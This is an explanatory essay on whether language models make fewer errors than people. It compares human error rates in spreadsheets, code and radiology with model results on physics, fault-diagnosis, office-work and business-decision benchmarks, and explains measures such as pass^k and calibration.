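# Whether language models become less fallible than humans, and where they fail systematically

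## What would it mean for a model to be less fallible than a person?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many also read images, and some work as agents, taking many steps in a row with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Comparing a model's fallibility with a person's requires looking at which mistakes each makes as well as how many, because a model can go wrong less often than a person and still fail where no person would, or fail in the same place every time.

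A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. At a press briefing in San Francisco on 22 May 2025, the news site TechCrunch asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, about hallucinations. Amodei said that it depends on how you measure it, but that he suspected AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reprinted the quotation from TechCrunch's report. Amodei was arguing that hallucinations need not prevent artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

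Gülen (2025), in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, presents Amodei's remark as speculation and mentions no data. Business Today reports that internal tests had shown Claude 3.5 beating people on structured factual quizzes, and that Amodei had cited such studies at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. That account is doubtful, because the article appeared on 26 May and VivaTech (2025) had announced its fair for 11 to 14 June. The article also doesn't name the quizzes or give any scores or the number of participants. The remark is therefore best read as an informed guess about the models of spring 2025, by someone with a commercial interest in them. It is still a useful starting point because it contains two separate claims, one about how often models err and one about how they err.

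### Why the same question can get different answers

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so an early draw affects everything after it. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the limit on how much they may write is called reasoning effort. This reasoning is drawn token by token in the same way, so two attempts at the same problem can follow different reasoning and reach different answers.

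A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often still produces different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

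The texts differ because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks higher. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which varies with traffic and which users can't see. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but generation was slower.

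Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A difference in wording is not necessarily an error, and even a change of position may not be one. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) note in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a model may change its position because the question has several reasonable readings or because the model has no preference among the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each question 20 times. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible with one another on 71% to 94% of the questions.

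### What an error rate depends on

An error rate is the share of attempts at a defined set of tasks that end in a wrong result. To compare a model's error rate with that of people, someone has to choose the tasks, the people, the conditions, and the judge.

Business Today limits Amodei's claim to "well-defined factual settings". This is a large restriction, because doing well on a quiz with one right answer per question is weak evidence that a model can draft a contract, where much of the difficulty is in noticing what the client left out.

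The comparison depends just as much on which people are chosen. A layperson, a specialist and a team whose members check one another will have different error rates on the same medical questions. Much of the finished work that people rely on comes from such teams. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that institutions have long built in corrections such as copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and counting surgical instruments. Comparing a model's first attempt with one bookkeeper's first attempt is therefore different from comparing it with a company's audited accounts, though both comparisons can be legitimate.

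A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the model, under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Few published tests report this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests for models that read images and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for participants, so readers of the remaining 48 cannot tell whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes to answer.

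Test conditions affect models' scores too. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, on machines with different amounts of computing capacity. Scores on the best- and worst-equipped machines differed by 6 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the top models in published rankings.

A model's measured error rate also depends on whether the test itself is sound. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had already found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. The agents' accuracy was markedly higher on the 26 sound tasks, so some of the apparent model errors were mistakes by the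 people who wrote the test.

### Two clerks with the same error rate

Even a carefully measured error rate covers only how often errors occur, not whether they repeat, how serious they are, or whether the person or model making them shows any doubt. An invented example shows how much repetition matters.

Two clerks each process 10,000 invoices in a leap year, and each gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. The first clerk makes random errors, which come from slips of attention and appear on some attempts at an input and not on others. The second clerk makes a systematic error, which recurs whenever the same kind of input appears. This clerk gets every invoice dated 29 February wrong and all the others right, and 200 invoices carry that date because the firm bills many customers at the end of the month.

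The firm can catch most of the first clerk's errors by having a colleague with the same 2% rate of random slips process every invoice again, independently. Both will make a mistake on the same invoice in about 4 cases (0.02 × 0.02 × 10,000). On about 392 other invoices only one of them will, and the firm can find these by checking where their results differ. Repetition doesn't help with the second clerk, who will get the same 200 invoices wrong on every pass, as will any colleague who learned the calendar from the same faulty manual. The firm can avoid those errors by giving invoices dated 29 February to someone else until the manual is corrected. It can't do the same for the first clerk, because nothing identifies the bad invoices in advance.

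The two clerks also affect the firm's finances differently. Suppose each mistake is worth £10. If the first clerk overcharges and undercharges equally often, most of the 200 errors cancel out and the firm ends the year about £140 up or down. If the second clerk always undercharges, the firm loses £2,000. An auditor who tests the second clerk on invoices from 2025, 2026 and 2027 will find no errors, because none of those years has a 29 February.

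For models, two measures pick up the difference. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Pass^k is the probability that k attempts are all correct. A more lenient relative, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds; *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) warns that it can hide poor reliability, since an agent that fails every third customer may still score very well on it. If an attempt at a given task succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then pass^k for that task is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score on a whole test is the average over its tasks. For the clerks, with ten attempts at each invoice, this gives:

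| | Clerk with random errors | Clerk who fails on 29 February |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 98% | 98% |
| pass@10 | almost 100% | 98% |
| pass^10 | about 82% | 98% |

A wide gap between pass@1 and pass^k therefore indicates random error, while no gap indicates systematic error. Real models fall in between, and on some inputs they fail seven times in ten. The table also shows why consistency is not good in itself. Rabanser and colleagues score it for each task as (2p − 1)². The score is 0 for a task that an agent completes half the time, and 1 for a task that it always completes or always fails.

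Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make nearly the same distinction in statistical terms. They put each question to a model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the total error into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to scatter among answers. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance. Graham and colleagues tested this measure on made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question. A model that chose the right answer eight times and a wrong one once got the maximum score, 1.000, because its one error counted entirely as variance. A model that chose the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once got 0.125. These scores seem fair as descriptions of the kind of error, but they don't show that the first model is plainly better, so the measure needs to be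 read alongside the plain error rate. Graham and colleagues object that the share can rise as a model becomes more accurate, even while the model changes its answers less often.

### Seriousness and doubt

Engineers in safety-critical fields distinguish errors by severity, whereas a count of failed tasks treats a misplaced comma and a deleted database the same. Rabanser and colleagues, who borrow from those fields, cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For AI agents, they multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They deliberately leave the result out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

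A model's doubt is useful when it helps people decide which answers to check. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that gives every answer with 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong 10%. To help with that, the model has to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, a separate property that Rabanser and colleagues measure as "discrimination".

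The clearest signal of doubt is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, but it complicates comparisons of error rates. Suppose a person faces 100 questions, answers 60 of them, gets 10 of those wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. A model answers all 100 and gets 15 wrong. The person's error rate is 10% and the model's is 15% over all the questions, but over the questions each answered, the person's rises to nearly 17% while the model's stays at 15%. Which of them is less fallible therefore depends on whether abstentions count in the denominator. The model also gives 35 more correct answers than the person, and whether those are worth 5 more wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

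### Three answers

People who disagree about whether models are less fallible than humans are often answering different questions.

For Amodei, a model is less fallible than a person if it makes errors less often. People often say false things with confidence, so he thinks models should be judged against what people actually do, and by that standard they may already be ahead on many tasks. He sees their remaining errors as a limitation to work on rather than a fundamental barrier. Testing both models and people on a given task can settle which make fewer errors on it.

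Others hold that the fault is in the design. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, says in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that AI gets things wrong "because it wasn't designed to get it right", and that a model does not understand the world because it does not inhabit it. These are brief magazine remarks with no experiment behind them, and they can be read in two ways. If the claim is that models cannot reach human error rates, then a model that reaches them on some task refutes the claim for that task. If the claim is that models are right only by a kind of luck, low error rates would not refute it, and support for it would come from inputs where that luck fails.

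Schneier and Sanders doubt that a single number is enough to compare models with people. They argue that AI mistakes are distinguished by their "weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity. People, they say, tend to err at the edges of what they know and often admit it, while a model may fail anywhere and sound just as sure. Their argument, made in January 2025, includes the factual claim that model errors do not cluster around particular topics. If that is true, model errors resemble the first clerk's, and repeated attempts should remove many of them. If model errors do cluster on particular inputs, they are closer to the second clerk's, and somebody has to find those inputs, as with the second clerk's 29 February.

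## How often do people make mistakes?

Researchers have studied human error for over a century, in fields from typing to nuclear power. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who studies spreadsheet errors, has compiled many of their results. According to his paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), researchers in different fields found in the 1980s that people made errors at nearly the same rate on tasks of similar difficulty. They reported these rates as base error rates, the average number of errors per 100 actions over a long period.

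### Base error rates

People make errors in 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions such as typing, according to Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008). For simple acts that need some thought, such as writing a formula or a line of code, the error rate is usually 1% to 5%. The boundary between the two is blurred. For example, people typically misspell 0.5% to 2.4% of words, according to *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008).

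These figures come partly from experiments and partly from company records. The largest sets of records come from code inspections, in which a team of programmers reads part of a program line by line and records every error it finds. Panko lists four sets, covering around 10,000 inspections. The average was 1.9 errors per 100 lines in more than 6,000 inspections, 2.0 in an American survey of software quality, 3.2 in 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems, and 3.7 in 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. The experiments give a similar result. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for which the researchers knew the right answers, and 3.9% of the cells were wrong.

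The inspection figures are probably too low, because inspectors can only count the errors they find. Panko estimates that a team finds 60% to 80% of all errors, which would put the true rates at roughly 2.4% to 6.2%. Even the newest of the four sets of records dates from 2006, and programmers now have tools that flag many errors as they type.

Other researchers have found lower rates in spreadsheets that organizations actually use. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites a study by Powell that found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. The formulas came from 50 working spreadsheets, whose sources included a bank, a college and two consulting companies. Panko's earlier review had found an average of 5.2%. Powell and colleagues also published a figure of 0.9%, which excludes cases where someone had typed a fixed number into a formula. Panko replies that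 Powell's team averaged just over three hours per spreadsheet, whereas auditors who found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells spent about a week on each. Neither side disputes that people get at least about 1% of formulas wrong.

### From one formula to a whole spreadsheet

An error in almost any formula in a spreadsheet makes the total wrong, so even a low error rate per formula can make a wrong total likely. If each of N formulas is wrong with probability C, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is (1 − C)^N, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − C)^N. With an error rate of 1% and 100 formulas, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

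| Error rate per formula | 10 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

The formula fits at least one experiment fairly well. In Panko's *Hitting the Wall*, 72 business students built a deliberately simple spreadsheet to price the construction of a wall. They got 1.7% of cells wrong, an average of 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, which implies about 24 cells per spreadsheet. The formula predicts that a third of such spreadsheets would contain an error, and 38% did.

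Treating every cell as a separate chance of error works less well when errors come in groups. Each separate mistake in Powell's 50 spreadsheets affected about ten cells on average, presumably because people write a formula once and then copy it. If someone fills 100 cells by writing ten formulas and copying each across ten cells, there are only ten chances to make a mistake. At 1% each, the risk of at least one error is about 10%, compared with 63% if all 100 formulas were written separately. This is why Panko's calculation counts only the formulas that a person wrote from scratch.

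Errors are very common in large working spreadsheets. Panko lists 85 that inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, examined for several days each, and 94% had errors. But the rate depends heavily on what inspectors count as an error. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) includes an audit of 273 spreadsheets in which only 11% counted as wrong, because the auditors reported only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment.

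### How many mistakes people catch

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In 1984 the psychologist Carl Martin Allwood observed students solving statistics problems and found that they detected and corrected only about half of their logical errors. They caught many of these while routinely looking back over their work, when they had no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

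Checking someone else's work is not much more reliable. Proofreaders find 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a real word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that do, such as "live" for "love". Panko wrote in 2008 that a programmer inspecting code alone finds 40% to 60% of the errors, but gave a range of 20% to 40% in 2016. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people checking spreadsheets found an average of 60% of the errors.

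Detection rates vary widely around that average, depending on the error. In one of the spreadsheet studies, experienced developers looked for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 10% found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the easiest, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because everything on the page may be correct. Panko puts the detection rate at close to zero for errors in a spreadsheet's overall design, which include omissions.

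### What counts as an error in medicine

A spreadsheet built for an experiment has a known right answer, but doctors usually have to decide afterwards whether another doctor's diagnosis was wrong, and they often disagree.

Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, studied 2,057 randomly chosen consultations at 21 general practices in England. Two experienced general practitioners separately read each patient's notes, from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after it, looking for cases in which the evidence available would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. They discussed every case that either had flagged and agreed on 89, or 4.3% of consultations. The rate was 7.4% among consultations that involved a new diagnosis. More than a third of the 89 errors caused the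 patient moderate or severe harm.

Before that discussion, the reviewers had flagged 207 consultations between them, but both had flagged the same consultation in only 35 cases. Counting only those 35 would have given an error rate of 1.7%, while counting all 207 would have given 10%. The 4.3% figure is therefore a considered judgment by two doctors, and another pair might have reached a different figure.

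Error rates can be higher in hospitals, partly because a hospital stay involves many decisions. Two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients on Swiss internal medicine wards and found at least one diagnostic error for 15% of the patients (*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*).

Radiology has a longer record of such studies because hospitals keep the images, so others can re-examine them. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites an average error rate of 3% to 5% in day-to-day work and 30% in retrospective studies. An error is commonly defined as an interpretation that differs substantially from the consensus of other radiologists. Brady, a radiologist, warns that many such cases are reasonable differences of opinion.

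Part of the gap between 4% and 30% comes from the choice of images. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, radiologists missed or misread about a third of films that contained an abnormality, but they err on about 4% of the usual clinical mix, where many films are normal. Hindsight matters too. In a study that Brady cites, radiologists looked at old mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% of the images when they didn't know about the diagnosis, and in 75% when they did.

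The error rate also depends on how serious a disagreement has to be to count as an error. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants checked 993 scans that trainees had reported while on call and disagreed with 14.5% of the reports. Only 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy that would alter the patient's treatment, and 1.8% had a major one. *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations that one company's radiologists read remotely. The company's quality committee confirmed major discrepancies in 0.15% of them. Across these studies, the error rate for radiologists ranges from 0.15% to 30%.

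Radiologists, like language models, can also give different answers to the same question. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original reports. They differed in a major way from a colleague's report in 26% of cases and from their own earlier report in 32%. *Let us talk about mistakes* gives comparable figures from a much older study of 5,000 chest X-rays, in which readers disagreed with one another on 30% and with themselves on 21%.

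### Mistakes that people repeat

Other human errors are systematic, in that many people make the same one. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, since a ten-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

Overconfidence is a systematic error that researchers have found in many settings. In an experiment that Panko describes, people who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. Their median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers asked who thought they were among the 14% without a mistake, well over half raised their hands. These were students, but experts show the same bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers more than 60,000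 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to believing false things.

This evidence weakens Schneier and Sanders's point that people often admit when they are near the limits of their knowledge. People may well do so when they notice the limit, but the spreadsheet builders did not know they had made a mistake.

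People can also make mistakes that seem absurd. Researchers at Harvard asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for small lumps in lung scans, and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average lump into the last scan. Twenty didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. They were concentrating on finding lumps, so a second radiologist with the same instructions would probably have missed the gorilla too.

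It is unclear how far training can remove such errors. Two minutes of training significantly improved the security officials' assessments. But in medicine, according to Brady, teaching doctors procedures for countering their biases has failed to reduce diagnostic errors.

### Fatigue and time pressure

A person's error rate also changes with working conditions. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead et al., 2024) analyzed 643 errors radiologists made reading scans at a large American hospital between 2014 and 2020. Shifts with no more than 19 scans had 1.34 known errors per 1,000 scans, while shifts with 67 to 90 scans had 3.03, or 2.3 times as many. The absolute rates are low because the hospital rechecked only a small sample of scans and so detected only a fraction of the errors. The comparison between shifts is more informative, though the researchers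 could not adjust for how difficult the scans were. If busy shifts included more easy scans, the real effect of workload is larger.

The radiologists who read scans remotely made their major errors an average of nine hours into a shift, with a peak between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 scans, compared with 68 for all shifts. Some difference would be expected even if the radiologists were equally careful with every scan, because a shift with more scans has more opportunities for error. Working at night seems to increase errors more on some tasks than on others. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major error rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, but 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels.

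Stress can have a larger effect. Panko reproduces 1983 estimates by the engineers Swain and Guttman. By these estimates, fairly high stress doubles an experienced worker's error rate on a task with set steps, and multiplies it by five on a task that requires diagnosis and decisions. For someone with less than six months' experience, the rate on the second kind of task is ten times the normal one. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, presumably because people stop paying attention.

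Better working conditions alone may not reduce errors much. Brady reports that limiting radiologists' hours, workload and interruptions had a negligible effect on errors where researchers have studied this. That is hard to reconcile with the findings on busy shifts, unless the changes were too small or something else causes much of the difference between shifts.

### How much checking helps

Because people can't avoid errors by trying harder, institutions add ways to catch them. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction in two accounts, so a wrong amount in one makes the totals disagree. Surgical teams read through checklists to catch omissions, which people seldom notice unaided. Some organizations have staff type in the same data twice and compare the results, which catches random slips such as a mistyped amount.

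Breast cancer screening offers a good measure of what a second reader adds. In the Netherlands, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screenings in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The total was 866, including cancers that came to light within about two years, so the second readers raised the share found from 71% to 81%. Some of the remaining cancers may not have been visible at the time of the screening. An earlier study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, found a smaller gain, from 63.9% to 68.6%, when the two readers had to agree before calling a woman back.

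Adding a second reader caught more cancers, but it also raised the number of healthy women called back for further tests from 2,312 to 2,842, or more than six extra false alarms for each additional cancer. Coolen and colleagues note that the first readers may have been less careful because they knew that someone else would look.

Adding people helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, and teams of three found 83%. If three people each missed 37% of the errors independently, together they would find 95% (1 − 0.37³). The teams found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone, although working as a group may also have held them back.

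Software companies reduce errors at least sixfold through testing. Programmers make mistakes in about 2% to 5% of lines when they first write them. After several stages of testing, which take about a third of the total effort, errors remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. A model with an error rate of 1% would do better than a programmer's first draft but worse than the tested code, so whether a model is more accurate than humans depends on how much the human work has been checked.

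## On which tasks do models already err less than people?

Human and model error rates usually come from different studies, with different tasks and definitions of an error, so comparing them proves little. Giving people and models the same tasks allows a sounder comparison. The studies that do this have had mixed results. In one, a model released in September 2026 solved 49 of 50 research calculations in physics and exposed mistakes in the experts' own solutions. In another, from the summer of 2026, the best model solved 57% of a set of business problems, while experts solved 92%.

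### Calculations with one right answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Most are variations on calculations that the contributors had already published, and none is a famous open question. For example, one problem requires repeating in four dimensions a calculation done for a five-dimensional spacetime, which gives a number that nobody can guess from the original result. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighboring fields would need considerably longer.

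Five models worked on the problems as agents that could write and run code. Each attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

| Problems solved, out of 50 | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

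With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It missed one problem, which none of the other models solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depends partly on wordplay on the terms in the question. Each agent had only one run, so the scores are imprecise. One failure in 50 is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to about 10%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Astra.

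The study's main weakness is that no panel of physicists took the same test, but it does include the experts' own solutions, which served as the answer key. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they checked with the experts, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones. Three such mistakes would amount to 6% of the set, a little above the 1% to 5% that Panko gives for simple acts that need some thought, and these calculations are far from simple. The true number could be higher, since the study would have missed any case where Astra and the expert made the same mistake.

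This is good evidence that Astra makes no more mistakes than a specialist working alone on this kind of calculation. It is weaker evidence about specialists who check each other's work, because the contributors corrected their solutions once someone gave them a reason to look again.

### Faults in machines and in patients

Many large buildings have monitoring systems that raise an alert when sensor readings match a rule. A technician then has to work out what is wrong. For example, if a chiller is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours, one likely explanation is the heater that keeps its oil warm.

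In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 such rules, written by engineers, into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. They gave 40 of these, each with four options, to nine engineering practitioners and 29 models. The practitioners averaged 45%, ranging from 25% to 67.5%, and the models averaged 56%, ranging from 25% to 80%. Seven models beat the best person, but none by a statistically significant margin. The best model led by only five questions, and because 29 models were compared, a model would have needed about 36 correct answers for its lead to be significant.

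All nine practitioners chose a wrong answer on 12 of the 40 questions, although the engineers who wrote the rules had classed all 12 as entry-level. Random guessing would produce about three such questions (0.75⁹ × 40). Either the practitioners shared some misconceptions, or the answer key reflects how the rule writers think more than what a working technician would do. The study's top model got 10 of the 12 right. If the answer key is the problem, part of the models' advantage comes from matching the rule writers' way of thinking.

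The models' advantage may also depend on the questions keeping their familiar form. De Silva and colleagues made another version in which they reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees". This made the original answer wrong and a new option, "None of the above", correct. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on the full set of ordinary questions, still picked the old answer 63% of the time and the right one only 21% of the time. The practitioners did not take this version, so it is unclear how many of them would have noticed the change. Opus 4.6 and the other leading models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are now out of date.

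In medicine the evidence is less direct. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, but gives no score for doctors. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue that models have done extremely well on sets of medical questions but poorly in realistic medical use. They cite a randomized study of models as medical assistants for the general public. Such a study measures how well patients do with a model's help, which depends on what they tell the model and whether they follow its advice. It doesn't establish whether a model would make fewer mistakes than a doctor reading the same notes. None of this gives an error rate for models to compare with the 4.3% of English general practice consultations in which reviewers found diagnostic errors.

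### Ordinary office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, with a test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations who average 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the test has 1,320 tasks, which call for work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. For each task, an expert in the field ranks a model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which, and the ranking counts as a win, tie or loss for the model.

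When OpenAI published the test in 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work. Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.2 won or tied 74.9% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives these figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
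| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The result tables in OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

A model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%, because these percentages count ties as well as wins. For example, if graders called 20% of the comparisons a tie, the model would win 40% and score 60%. In general, equal quality gives a score of (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of ties. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% would therefore indicate equal quality only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties. If ties were less common than that, graders preferred GPT-5.5's work more often than they preferred the professionals'.

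But graders' preferences don't measure how often a model errs. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of comparisons, but its work in those may have been correct and only less thorough, and both pieces may have contained mistakes when it won. The score also doesn't measure how bad a loss was. Graders can easily miss a wrong formula in an attractive spreadsheet. In the 2025 results, The Decoder, a technology news site, found that models did better against professionals on spreadsheets and other visual formats than on plain text, and suggested that neat layout had influenced the graders.

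### One script for 7,700 datasets

Perrett and colleagues object to conclusions drawn from tests like GDPval because an average can hide rare but enormous mistakes. To measure the size of mistakes, they reused a statistics competition from 2016. Each entrant wrote one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, having seen only a detailed description of the data. The organizers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects and could measure each estimate's error. Teams of statisticians with doctorates had submitted nine entries.

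Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, OpenAI's most advanced coding model at the time, and had it write 20 programs independently. Three didn't run, five gave absurd results, and four did poorly. The other eight had typical errors comparable to those of the middling human entries, but were worse at stating how uncertain their estimates were. None of the 20 matched the best human entries.

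The absurd results came from subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations that were hardest to estimate. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large in this field, but two of the programs were typically wrong by more than 100 billion. Typical errors varied far less among the human entries, with a standard deviation of 0.029, than among the model's programs, where it was 709 even after Perrett and colleagues left out the two worst.

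Most of this looks like random error, since the same instructions led to a good program 40% of the time. Running all 17 working programs and taking the median estimate for each dataset would have avoided the wild values, because the median can be wild only if at least nine of the 17 estimates are. Perrett and colleagues did not try this. They also don't describe having the model test and repair its programs, which would probably have fixed at least the three that didn't run.

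However, none of the model's 20 programs used Bayesian additive regression trees, a family of methods that has repeatedly been among the best for this kind of problem. More attempts might never have produced one that did. The model did best when it used an existing software package to handle the difficult statistics, and it repeatedly made mistakes when it wrote a method from scratch.

The study covers one task and one model, which OpenAI has replaced several times since. The human competitors were also likely to be better and more motivated than the average statistician, because they chose to enter a competition in their own specialty. But the comparison shows why it matters to run a model more than once. With a single run, researchers might have gotten one of the eight good programs and concluded that the model was about as good as the experts, or one of the five absurd ones and concluded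 that it was useless.

### Decisions with unstated requirements

*EuroExec*, by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) at the company Sovrano AI, reports the widest gap in favor of people. The researchers had 47 professionals write 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases the professionals had worked on. Each question describes a situation in about 200 words and states a goal, but leaves out the steps for reaching it. For example, a question about staffing in Germany might not mention that the company has to involve its works council, the body that represents employees. The writer of each question also wrote a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

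Two experts graded every answer without knowing who or what had written it. An answer counted as a solution if it covered at least 60% of the checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on general quality.

| | Solved | Share of checklist covered | General quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% | 4.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% | 3.91 |
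| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% | 3.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% | 3.64 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% | 3.41 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% | 3.04 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. A more serious problem with the human score is that the experts who wrote the 33 human answers had also written those questions and their checklists, so they knew exactly which points the graders would look for. On general quality, where that knowledge helps less, Fable 5 scored only 0.19 points lower than the experts. Most of the difference in the share of problems solved comes from the checklists.

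The choice of questions also put the models at a disadvantage. Before accepting a question, Arnal and colleagues tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. If Haiku covered more than 60% of the checklist on average, the writer had to change the question or the checklist and try again, which took about 30 attempts per question. The pass mark for a solution was also 60%, so Haiku would be expected to fail almost all the questions in the set. Fable 5's score of 57% on EuroExec therefore doesn't mean that it would fail 43% of the questions executives ordinarily ask. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, kept the physics problems that models could solve.

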